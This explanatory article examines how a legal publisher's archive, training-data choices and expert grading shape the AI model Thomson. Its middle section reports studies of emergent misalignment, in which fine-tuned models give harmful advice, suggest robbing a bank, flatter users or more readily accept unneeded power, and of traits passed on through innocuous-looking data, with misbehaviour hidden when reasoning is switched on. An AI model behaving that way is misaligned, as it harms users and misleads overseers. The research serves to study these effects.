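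An index can also determine how many examples each subject gets. Thomson Reuters alleges that the contractors went through the Key Number System topic by topic and wrote a memo for each headnote they found. According to a calculation in one set of project instructions, a single topic within the law of forgery would yield 293 memos. If the contractors worked this way, the subjects with the most headnotes supplied the most training questions, regardless of how often people needed help with them. Bibas found that the facts about Ross's use of the index were still in dispute and left them for trial.

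Long before anyone trained a language model on an index, the legal scholars Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic argued in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?* (1989) that the standard legal indexes, including West's, work rather like DNA. They help lawyers reproduce existing ideas and make it hard to find or even think of new ones. For instance, a lawyer whose client faced discrimination as a Black woman might have to search under race and then under sex, find nothing that fits, and conclude that no such claim exists. Delgado and Stefancic relied on argument and examples and did not measure what lawyers found.

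Lawyers depend less on headings now that they can search the full text of opinions, but search engines return different cases for the same search. For *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian, ran the same 50 searches in six legal databases and compared the first ten cases from each. On average, about 40% of the cases appeared in only one database and about 7% appeared in all six.

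Westlaw had the highest share of relevant results, at 67%. This fits the view that editors' work improves a search engine, though Mart could not separate the effect of headnotes from that of the product's other features. All these databases have changed since 2017, but at the time, developers who treated the top results as right answers would have got quite different training sets depending on which database they used.

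### Structure that nobody writes down

Professional documents also have a structure that no editor added. Chen and colleagues made training examples for Thomson from this structure, which they call an ontology. An ontology lists the kinds of things a document deals with and how they relate. For a court opinion, it includes facts, issues and rules. An issue arises from certain facts, a rule addresses an issue, and the court applies a rule to a fact.

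To make the examples, a language model reads an opinion and records these connections as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Software then picks one point, such as an issue, and follows fixed paths from it. Some of the points it reaches become the question and others become the right answer. Points of the same kind that no path reached become the wrong answer. Nobody has to write questions by hand, and the same paths work on every opinion with the same structure.

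One of the examples comes from a lawsuit against prosecutors. They had allegedly directed a police investigation before the indictment, which included ordering an incomplete polygraph test, telling the police not to test DNA and relying on a witness who wasn't credible. They had also allegedly impeded a cold case investigation by coercing witnesses and threatening police officials. The issue was whether they had qualified immunity, a defence for officials who have not broken clearly established law. Given these facts and the issue, the model has to name the most important rules that apply. The opinion contained at least five candidates:

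| Rule in the opinion | Connection to the issue | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified immunity protects officials who did not violate clearly established law or who acted reasonably | Addresses the issue directly | Preferred answer |
| A complaint survives a motion to dismiss only if its facts make the claim plausible | Addresses the issue directly | Preferred answer |
| Prosecutors have absolute immunity for acts closely tied to court proceedings, but not for unrelated investigative work | The court applied it to the same facts | Preferred answer |
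| A local government is liable if its policy or custom caused the injury, but not merely because it employed the wrongdoer | No path in the graph | Rejected answer |
| District attorneys sued in their official capacity can share the state's immunity | No path in the graph | Rejected answer |

The rule on absolute immunity was the hardest to collect. In the graph it addresses a neighbouring issue, so a direct path from the qualified immunity issue to its rules would have missed it. A longer path through the facts reached it because the court had applied the rule to both sets of facts. The rule belongs in the answer because it explains why qualified immunity matters. The prosecutors were allegedly investigating, which absolute immunity does not cover, so they needed the weaker defence of qualified immunity. The court held that they did not have it at that early stage of the case.

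Without the longer path, the software could have used the absolute immunity rule as a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues describe their rejected answers as wrong by construction, apart from errors in building the graph. These errors matter because a single missing line can turn a correct rule into an example of a wrong answer.

The two rejected rules are also good law, and a lawyer for the person suing would need to know both. They concern who else might be liable, and a county can usually pay more than a prosecutor. An experienced lawyer might well mention the county to a client who had asked only about the prosecutors. In the training pair, the rule about the county is part of the worse answer because the court dealt with it under a different issue. This is fair for an exercise about only one issue, and law students practise the same discipline. But a model trained on many such pairs may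 become less likely to mention useful things the user didn't ask about.

The categories used to label legal text are harder to apply than they look. *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) sorts about 2.9 million sentences from opinions of the US Supreme Court and Texas criminal appeals into facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusions and "other". A language model assigned the first labels, and people reviewed those that seemed doubtful. According to the labelling guidelines, many sentences about an issue could also pass for facts, and a sentence that cites a rule and applies it to the case has to count as a rule, not as analysis.

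Human checking gave an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but they could apply other guidelines just as consistently. If a sentence that applied a rule counted as analysis, the same opinions would appear to contain fewer rules and more reasoning.

"Fact" is a particularly loose category. The guidelines include testimony, and their example of a fact reads like a lawyer's question to a witness. In the prosecutors' case, the "facts" were one side's allegations, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case early assumes that properly pleaded allegations are true. Chen and colleagues' example keeps the word "allegedly". If the software dropped that word when it built the graph, the model would train on accusations as though they were proven.

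Exclusive access matters less with this method than it did with headnotes. The prosecutors' example needs only the text of the opinion, so a rival could build similar graphs without Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters would still have an advantage with practice guides and other documents it owns.

### Billing codes as labels for illness

Hospitals produce labels for nearly every patient. After a patient goes home, staff read the notes and assign codes from a standard list of diseases and procedures, and insurers use the codes to decide what to pay. A developer can give a model the patient's notes and test results and train it to predict the codes. Using the codes as labels is much cheaper than paying doctors to review thousands of records, but it treats a billing record as a diagnosis.

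Billing codes can differ widely from the conditions patients actually had. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (Rhee et al., 2017) used records from 409 hospitals to study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It compared billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock with a definition based on clinical data, such as blood cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. Doctors reviewed 510 patients' records to establish who had sepsis. The codes identified only 32.3% of the true cases, while the clinical definition identified 69.7%. About 75% of the patients with a code had sepsis.

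If a model were trained on those codes, about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would be labelled in its training data as not having it. The model could miss most cases and still do well in the developer's own test, because the test would use the same codes. Ross's validation had the same weakness.

Between 2009 and 2014, the rate of sepsis measured from the codes rose by about 10% a year, while the rate measured from clinical data stayed roughly flat. Doctors may have become more alert to sepsis, and hospitals may have had financial reasons to record it. A model trained on codes from the later years would probably find sepsis more often than one trained on codes from the earlier years, though patients were about as likely to have it.

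Sepsis is an unusually difficult case because doctors disagree about its definition, and even the clinical criteria missed many patients. Codes are much more reliable for conditions like a broken hip, which shows up on an X-ray and leads to an operation. American hospitals also moved to a new code list in 2015, so the exact figures are out of date. A developer would have to repeat the comparison with records for each condition the model is supposed to recognise.

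### What never enters the record

All these methods depend on someone having made and kept a record. Most legal disputes never produce a court opinion. If an office's air conditioning fails and the landlord offers a month's free rent, the tenant may well accept, and no court will hear about it. Even among civil cases filed in American federal courts, only around 1% reach a trial. Judges decide some of the others on written submissions, but many settle, often on confidential terms.

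George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that people tend to settle when both sides expect the same result, so the disputes that reach judgment are disproportionately the uncertain ones. A model trained on court opinions therefore gets many close cases and few obvious ones. It can learn how judges reason about a tenant's claim, but the opinions contain little evidence of what a tenant with a strong claim usually gets.

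Federal appeals courts also designate more than four in five of their opinions as "unpublished". Despite the name, most are online and lawyers may cite them, but they generally do not bind later courts. Judges often keep them short and leave out the background, since the parties already know it. Many concern prisoners or people without lawyers.

Short opinions may drop out again when a developer selects training material. The software that Chen and colleagues used screened each document for substance before writing questions from it. It looked for definite facts, explanations that made sense on their own, and step-by-step reasoning with words such as "because" and "therefore", and it rejected brief or superficial material. A four-sentence ruling against a prisoner's appeal would have had little chance of passing.

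Professional records also contain few questions worded by the people the profession serves. Chen and colleagues partly made up for this by having the software write some questions from a particular point of view. By default, 10% of the questions took a judge's view, 5% a lawyer's and 5% a layperson's, with the same material in plain language. But a model wrote the layperson's questions from a document that already contained the answer. A tenant who doesn't know the law has a rule about broken air conditioning would ask a vaguer question and might leave out the most important fact.

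Records in other professions have similar gaps. A doctor's notes stop when the patient stops coming, whether the treatment worked or the patient couldn't afford another visit. A financial analyst who thinks badly of a company can stop covering it instead of telling clients to sell, and the archive then contains no negative report.

Some of the missing legal material exists in private files. Liability insurers know what thousands of claims settled for, and law firms keep the agreements they negotiated. A developer with access to these files could train a model on outcomes that don't appear in court opinions, but much of the material is confidential and the clients would have to agree to its use.

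## What further training on professional text changes in a model

Developers usually use continued pre-training to train a model on a professional corpus. The model learns the patterns that occur frequently in the text, so developers influence what it learns by choosing which documents to train on and how often to repeat them. Chen and colleagues describe these choices in detail for Thomson.

### Where Thomson came from

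Thomson Reuters launched Thomson on 24 August 2026, first for reviewing large sets of documents in CoCounsel Legal, its AI assistant for lawyers. The company spent about $40 million on people and computing over two years, according to *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (Gillin, 2026). The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 because Chen and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and reason through problems. They made a smaller version of Thomson from another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B.

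Starting from a finished model makes it harder to tell where a tendency comes from. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on a great deal of text before Thomson Reuters began, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over that text. If Thomson drafts a lease that favours the landlord, the cause could be Practical Law's templates or leases in Alibaba's training data. Giving Thomson and the original Qwen model the same request would help separate the two.

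Chen and colleagues adjusted the values that Qwen expressed before they began continued pre-training. Preference training and reinforcement learning came afterwards.

### Choosing one token in a hundred

The team trained the model on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 1% of a pool of more than 19 trillion. The pool combined public text with Thomson Reuters' own material, including court opinions, statutes, contracts, regulatory filings, practice guidance and decades of news. DatologyAI, which prepares training data, worked with the company to select the training text.

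The software removed exact duplicates from some sources. This is routine for web pages, but in a professional corpus repetition is informative. If a thousand landlords use an identical lease, the copies show that the lease is standard. Deduplication keeps only one of them, but it keeps all of a thousand leases that differ only in names and dates. The engineers who set the rule for each source therefore influenced how often each kind of lease appeared in the training data, probably without thinking of it as a legal question.

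Thomson's training used sequences of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, and a long lease fills several of them. A title such as *Retail Lease (Pro-Landlord Long Form)* appears at the start of the first. Unless the software repeats the title in later sequences, the model has little to indicate which party the clauses there favour.

Quality filters, some of them simple rules and others models, then discarded documents that were very short, repetitive or badly formatted, and selected fluent text that was dense with information. Like the screening of documents for preference training, these filters favour people who write for publication. A tenant's brief and repetitive statement to a housing court would probably be discarded, even if it was the only account of the tenant's side.

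The team used test scores to decide how strict the filters should be. It tried its recipe on two small open models, with public text in place of the company's archive, and judged the results on public tests. The legal questions came from the American law school admission test, the law section of a general exam for AI models, and LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. Most have one correct answer. A recipe chosen this way should be good at keeping text that helps a model find a rule, but it is less likely to favour text that sets out both sides' usual clauses, because the tests seldom cover them.

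Chen and colleagues then upsampled some documents, meaning they included them more than once, to match the tasks that Thomson would perform in its target fields. Thomson Reuters chose those tasks, and it had commercial reasons to base them on its customers' needs. A company with thousands of commercial contracts to review is more likely to be a customer than a tenant facing eviction, so commercial contracts are more likely to appear several times.

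A language model wrote the synthetic third of the final mix by rephrasing selected documents. The team identified six abilities that its chosen tests required, such as summarising a document and doing calculations under formal rules, and chose rewrite formats that would exercise them. People assessed which models were fit for the rewriting, but this assessment did not cover individual rewrites. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text contains invented statements and plan to reduce these in the next round.

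Changes of tone are harder to catch than invented content. For example, a practice note might say that a court "may well" reduce the rent after a long breakdown, while a question-and-answer version says that the tenant is entitled to a reduction. If this happened often, the model would learn to sound more certain than the lawyers who wrote the notes.

The remaining third was general text, known as replay data, which DatologyAI supplied from its own collection of web pages, mathematics, computer code and text in several languages. Other developers use a larger share of general text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, used 80% general and 20% legal text for a Chinese legal model. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALMIDM*, found that training a Korean model on a mixture gave better results on most of the legal tasks than training it on purely legal text.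 So general text may help a model use the professional text, as well as protecting its other skills.

### How frequency becomes habit

Continued pre-training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible over a text of T tokens:

loss(θ) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁; θ)

Here wₜ is the token that came next, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. Each token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is near 1 and a lot when p is near 0. Wu and colleagues write the same objective as a sum to be maximised.

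Nothing in the formula depends on whether a statement is true or fair. Suppose a lease has reached the point where it deals with broken air conditioning. In a fraction f of the documents the next words are "rent shall not abate", meaning that the full rent stays due, and in the rest they are something else. If the model gives the phrase a probability of q, its average loss at that point is

−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

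The slope of this curve is −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), which is zero only at the minimum, where q = f. If f is 20%, the loss is 0.50 when q is 20%, 0.64 when q is 5%, and 0.69 when q is 50%. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would therefore use the phrase exactly as often as it appears in that text.

Upsampling changes f, the share of leases in the training mix that contain the phrase. Suppose 20 of 100 leases contain it, and the developer includes those 20 four times each, perhaps because customers often review leases of that type. The mix then has 80 copies with the phrase and 80 without it, so the phrase appears in 50% of the leases in the mix, although the leases themselves have not changed. In general, if the leases with the phrase are each included k times and the rest once, their share goes from f to kf/(kf + 1 − f).

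Replay data does little to offset this. Web pages about football lower the phrase's share of all the text, but the model predicts each word from the words before it, and those pages almost never contain a half-finished clause about air conditioning. Among documents that do contain one, the phrase's share is still 50%. A label helps much more. If "pro-landlord" appears somewhere before the clause, the model can learn one frequency for leases with the label and another for the rest.

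A user may also see a stronger slant than the one in the training text. If the landlord's clause has a probability of 55% and the assistant always picks the most likely wording, every tenant who asks will get that clause.

Real models do not reach the minimum, because they start with habits of their own and training stops before the new text has replaced them. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect legal answers. When half the training answers were obviously wrong, the model gave 6 dangerous or harmful answers out of 100. It gave 37 when 75% were wrong and 87 when 90% were. With subtle errors, the figures were 0, 9 and 76. The base model's existing habits apparently limited the effect of the errors until errors were a large majority of the training answers. Those habits may not limit the effect of a landlord's clause in the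 same way, because the clause is not an error.

### What merging keeps

Continued pre-training damaged some of the skills that Alibaba had taught the model. Chen and colleagues recovered most of them by merging, which means taking a weighted average of each parameter before and after continued pre-training:

merged = (1 − λ) × before + λ × after

With λ at 0 the new training disappears, and with λ at 1 all of it stays.

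To find a good setting, the researchers trained versions at four learning rates (which control how far each step moves the parameters) and on four amounts of text, from 20 billion to 200 billion tokens. They merged each version in several proportions, then gave them all the same amount of later training. Heavy training followed by a merge that kept a smaller part of it did best on both professional and general tests. Lighter training without a merge also protected general skills, but the model learned less about its field. After the later training, those lightly trained versions were no better than a model that had skipped continued pre-training.

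The formula moves the parameters back towards their old values whether the change had removed an ability or taught the model to prefer landlords' clauses. Suppose the model used "rent shall not abate" 20% of the time before continued pre-training and 50% afterwards. If the log-odds of the phrase changed linearly with λ, a merge at λ = 0.3 would reduce its use to about 27%. Neural networks are not that regular, so this is only a rough guide.

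A developer shouldn't rely on merging to remove a bias, though. The best merged models did better on professional tests than the model without continued pre-training, so they had kept some of what that training taught them, and could have kept habits too. Preference training could also strengthen a habit that merging had weakened. The tests measured skill, so a model could score well whether or not it favoured landlords.

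### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

Since 2025, several experiments have found that training a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on others. If professional text has the same effect, a model that learns to prefer landlords' clauses might also change how it handles subjects other than leases. Similarly, a developer who licensed medical articles for their facts might change how the model answers questions about money.

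The best-known effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give bad answers on one subject becomes harmful on unrelated ones. Turner and colleagues built training sets of harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results as showing that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

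Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, ran a larger comparison. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested the copies on 44 questions that might draw out harmful answers. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, which is a concern for professions, where mistakes usually sound competent.

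The misaligned copies also showed more activity in an internal feature that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. This is probably because imitating a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to predict bad advice, and the model then adopts the character's other behaviour too. Professional text could conceivably have a similar effect, for instance if a model learned to predict landlords' leases by writing as a landlord's lawyer.

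Most professional text is correct, so it matters how much bad advice is needed to produce the effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller relative of Thomson's base model, on 6,000 medical questions from Turner and colleagues' data. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers and used correct answers to the same questions for the rest. Kaplan then tested the model on new medical questions and, separately, on whether it would turn down money, access or influence that its task didn't need.

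| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical answers, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 54% |
| Fall in how often the model turned down extra power, with reasoning | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point | 12 points |
| The same fall, without reasoning | 5 points | 15 points | 30 points | 43 points |

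The falls are relative to a copy of the model trained only on correct advice. The medical figures are somewhat too low because the grading model detected only 77% of known harmful answers.

Letting the model reason before answering hid most of the change. A domain model could therefore pass a test with reasoning switched on and behave much worse in a product that switches it off to save time. The rate at which a Llama model turned down extra power was 41 points lower after training on risky financial advice than after training on prudent advice.

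Training only on correct medical answers also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Compared with the original models, the refusal rate fell by 31 percentage points for Qwen without reasoning and by 19 points for Llama. The test had only 35 requests and could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more, so the Llama figure is borderline. Kaplan also treats both figures as exploratory. But this result is closer to a professional publisher's situation than most of the others, because it involved no bad data.

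Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, spreads from one subject to others more easily than bad advice does. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The models then flattered users about as often on other subjects, such as finance and sport. Unsafe medical advice also spread, but less completely.

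For each pair of subjects, the habit's rates in the old and new subject fell close to one straight line across all five models when plotted on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Changing common settings such as the learning rate moved a model along the line, so the habit spread less only if the model also learned it less well. Restricting training to the last three layers of the network reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of sycophancy. A lot of legal writing argues for whoever pays for it. If training on that writing taught a model to agree with its user, the model would probably do so on other subjects too.

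Some of these findings are fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and got misalignment again. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove it. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared. Professional text also differs from chat in length and layout, so a careful test of its effects would need to control for those differences.

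Mixing in ordinary text may offer some protection against misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training six models on data that was half ordinary chat and half harmful advice from Turner and colleagues' datasets. Only one, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at 18%. This is encouraging for Thomson, whose training mix was about a third general text, although only a little of that text was instructions and answers.

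### Old facts and hidden preferences

Fine-tuning on harmless facts can also have side effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then often answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention, while copies trained on modern bird names did not.

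Much old legal text is still valid. Westlaw draws on more than 150 years of legal publishing, and a rule from 1890 can still bind a court. A model that learned the period's outlook along with the rule might advise a tenant as if modern protections did not exist. This is less likely than in the bird example, because a legal archive also contains recent opinions and most of its documents carry dates. It is also easy to test for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes 81 questions for detecting a nineteenth-century persona, such as what year the model would write at the top of a letter, and anyone could ask a domain model the same questions.

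A model trained on synthetic rewrites may also pick up traits of the model that wrote them, even traits unrelated to the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experimental procedure, in which researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the sequences and ask it about animals. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known case, the teacher preferred owls, and the student's rate of choosing owls as its favourite animal rose from about 12% before training to more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

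*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later traced the effect largely to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the effect, and adding it to a model without the trait was enough to produce the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

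Transfer works most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model. If Thomson Reuters used a Qwen model for its rewrites, some of that model's preferences could have passed to Thomson through text that looked neutral. Using a model from another family would have carried much less risk. The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues updated all of Thomson's weights, so Thomson is less at risk if that explanation is right.

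Choosing which texts a model trains on may be enough to pass a trait to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions a method that picks existing examples that a teacher model with the trait would favour. Thomson's model-based quality filters also pick existing text, though nobody designed them to select for a trait. To check whether such filters pass on traits, someone could train two copies of a small model on documents chosen by different filters and compare the copies' answers.

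### Why some training stays narrow

Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models directly on cases that resembled a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In a professional archive, a lease template shows what to write, while a practice note may also explain why, so training on the note could well have the wider influence.

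The role a model plays during training also affects how widely it applies what it learns. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, each on one of four habits, such as sycophancy or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 standing instructions. Habits learned under an instruction close to the model's normal role as a helpful assistant tended to spread to other instructions, while those learned under a more unusual role tended not to. The correlation between distance from the normal role and how narrowly the habit applied was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

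A developer could apply this to leases by training a model on pro-landlord templates with an instruction to act for a landlord. The habit of favouring landlords might then appear mainly when a user asks for that role. Continued pre-training normally includes no such instruction, so the result may not apply to a model trained on the templates alone.

The base model also affects where problems appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Two companies that trained different base models on the same archive might therefore get different side effects.

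### Constructed data and ordinary text

The researchers who found these spreading effects built or selected their data to have one consistent trait, such as harmful advice or outdated names. None of the experiments described here trained a model on an ordinary professional corpus, such as a publisher's court opinions or a hospital's notes, and then tested it for changes on unrelated subjects. A real archive contains the work of thousands of people who disagree with one another, so a model trained on it is less likely to take on a single character. But an archive can also have a consistent slant that its owner has never noticed.

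In the closest test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text from other fields: computer code, solutions to maths problems, and general questions with answers. For each kind of text, they compared a sound set with a flawed one. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent. Among models with less than 5% incoherent answers, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The flawed sets did only slightly more harm than the sound ones, and the feature for dubious characters activated only weakly.

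Training on ordinary human mistakes therefore seems to affect a model's other behaviour much less than training on deliberately wrong advice written by a model. However, Wang and colleagues did not rule out the effect in human data, and maths solutions don't take a client's side, as some professional text does.

Thomson Reuters is well placed to run the missing experiment. Chen and colleagues produced versions of the same model trained on different amounts of professional text while they were testing learning rates and merging. They could ask each version to draft the air-conditioning clause without naming a side, and then to settle a dispute that has nothing to do with property. If versions trained on more of the text produced the landlord's clause more often, the text would be the likely cause. The responses to the dispute would show whether the preference extended beyond leases.

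## How expert graders and the model's owner define a good answer

Continued pre-training gives a model habits but does not teach it which answers to prefer. Developers do that afterwards with preference training and reinforcement learning, both of which require them to define a good answer. For Thomson, the definition came partly from documents in Thomson Reuters's archive and partly from criteria that legal experts wrote or refined, and judge models applied both. A separate public document set the model's political and ethical values.

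People used to do more of the grading themselves. In the method behind ChatGPT, people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the chatbot was trained to score well with the second model. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) dates to 2023, adjusts the chatbot directly on the pairs and needs no second model. Chen and colleagues used this method first, then reinforcement learning, which takes more computing power.

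### How a pair of answers changes a model

The version of preference training that Chen and colleagues used makes this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

loss = −log σ(β × (h₁ − h₂)) + α × imitation loss

Here h₁ is the average change per token in the log-probability the model gives the preferred answer, compared with the start of training, and h₂ is the same average for the rejected answer. Averaging keeps long answers from counting more because of their length. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the loss is to the gap between h₁ and h₂. The imitation loss is the loss from continued pre-training, applied only to the preferred answer.

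Suppose the landlord's clause on broken air conditioning is the preferred answer and the tenant's clause is the rejected one. At the start h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so the first term is 0.69. With β at 5, it falls to 0.31 if h₁ rises to 0.1 and h₂ falls to −0.1. The same happens if h₁ falls to −0.1 and h₂ falls to −0.3, because the term depends only on the gap between them. In the second case, the model has become less likely to write either clause. The imitation term guards against this by training the model to write the preferred answer.

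In the first of two rounds, the team set α separately for each collection of examples. They made it large where the facts or the format were strict, and small or zero for qualities such as style and helpfulness, where several answers could be equally good. α therefore reflects the owner's opinion on whether a kind of question has one right answer. The model would learn to reproduce the landlord's clause if α were large, but only to rank it above the tenant's if α were zero.

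### Documents as answer keys

For much of the professional material in the first round, the document from which software had written a question also served as the answer key. The competing models answered without seeing the document, though the model in training also produced an answer with the help of hints:

1. A critic model read the document and restated it as an argument organised around the question.
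2. The model in training, which saw only the question, listed the points it would have to settle and planned an approach.
3. The critic compared this reasoning with the restated document and gave one piece of guidance, such as a missing insight or a flaw to correct.
4. The model extended its reasoning, and steps 3 and 4 repeated until the critic was satisfied or the rounds ran out.
5. The model wrote an answer from its own reasoning, still without having seen the document.

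Chen and colleagues point out that the judge that then chose between the answers could read the document, so it could catch an answer that sounded strong but was subtly wrong. It probably did this better than a judge without the document would have, and for a tiny fraction of what lawyers would charge.

The practitioner who wrote the document, however, was answering a different question. A practice note for landlords' lawyers might recommend keeping the full rent due during repairs. If the software turns that note into a general question about who bears the cost of a breakdown, an answer that mentions the tenant's right to a reduction could be legally correct and still rank below one that follows the note. The judge can detect a departure from the document but has no particular reason to notice that the document favours landlords. A tenant's lawyer would notice this at once, but no lawyer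 is involved at that point.

The second round trained the model on steps of longer research tasks, and some of its pairs depended on how well the retrieved documents supported each statement. One pair concerned McKenzie friends, lay people who help someone without a lawyer in court. Both responses summarised an English practice note and warned that it did not govern the Scottish courts in question. The rejected summary added that English courts let McKenzie friends speak for a litigant "in exceptional circumstances" and cited a case, but the note contained neither that threshold nor the case. It scored 0.71 for factuality, and the preferred summary, which kept closer to the note, scored 0.94.

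This rule makes sense for a research assistant, because readers need to be able to check its citations. But it measures how faithful an answer is to the retrieved document, and a faithful answer can still be poor if the document is poor. If a library has ten notes for landlords and one for tenants, a perfectly faithful model will mostly report what landlords' lawyers think.

### What the question weights show

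By default, 10% of the questions were written from a judge's point of view and covered matters such as ambiguities and the limits of a ruling. Another 5% were written from a lawyer's point of view and covered legal doctrine, compliance and consequences for the client. A further 5% took a layperson's point of view, and 30% involved general reasoning about the document. The remaining half was divided equally among five exercises, such as changing the facts or comparing a related case.

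The weights show that Thomson Reuters had thought about perspective and planned as many questions for the public as for lawyers. They are settings for drawing questions. Later filters discarded some of those questions, and the questions were one of several collections in the first round, so the weights don't show that 5% of Thomson's training served the public.

The team used an automated search to choose each collection's share of the training mixture. They trained models on different mixtures, scored them on in-house tests and used the results to pick the next mixtures to try. The best mixture reached a combined score of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for one tuned by hand. If an in-house test had rewarded plain explanations, the search would therefore have increased the share of any collection that taught them, whatever the weights inside that collection.

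The 80% of questions without a stated point of view are probably not neutral either, because they came from documents written mostly by professionals for other professionals. None of the nine question types distinguishes landlords from tenants, or the two sides of any other dispute. A layperson's question about a lease could come from a landlord or a tenant, and the judge would check the answer against the same document in both cases.

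### Scoring answers against a rubric

For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues asked experts to write questions like the ones they put to AI in their daily work. The experts wrote only about their own areas. They were told not to use a language model and to choose questions for which they had a clear idea of the correct answer. Choosing such questions makes grading easier, but it leaves out many of the questions on which competent lawyers disagree, where the choice of grader matters most.

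Training favours or discourages each of the model's answers according to its advantage, which depends on how the judge scored the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four drafts of a clause score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Drafts that score 0.94, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.98 have the same advantages. When the model already writes good drafts, the judge's slight preference can therefore change it as much as a serious difference in quality would.

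For general reasoning, drafting and commercial transactions, the rubric has four to six criteria, each scored from 1 to 7. The scores are combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. The result is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The geometric mean punishes a single failing much more than an ordinary average does:

| Draft | Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
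|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent apart from one failing | 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Fairly good throughout | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Excellent apart from one failing, six criteria | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |

An ordinary average would rank the first draft above the second, but the geometric mean reverses the order. It also strongly rewards improvement on the worst criterion. Raising the 1 in the first draft to a 2 increases the geometric mean by 19%, while raising a 6 to a 7 on any four-part rubric increases it by only 4%. The third row shows that the same low score reduces the mean less when there are six criteria than when there are four.

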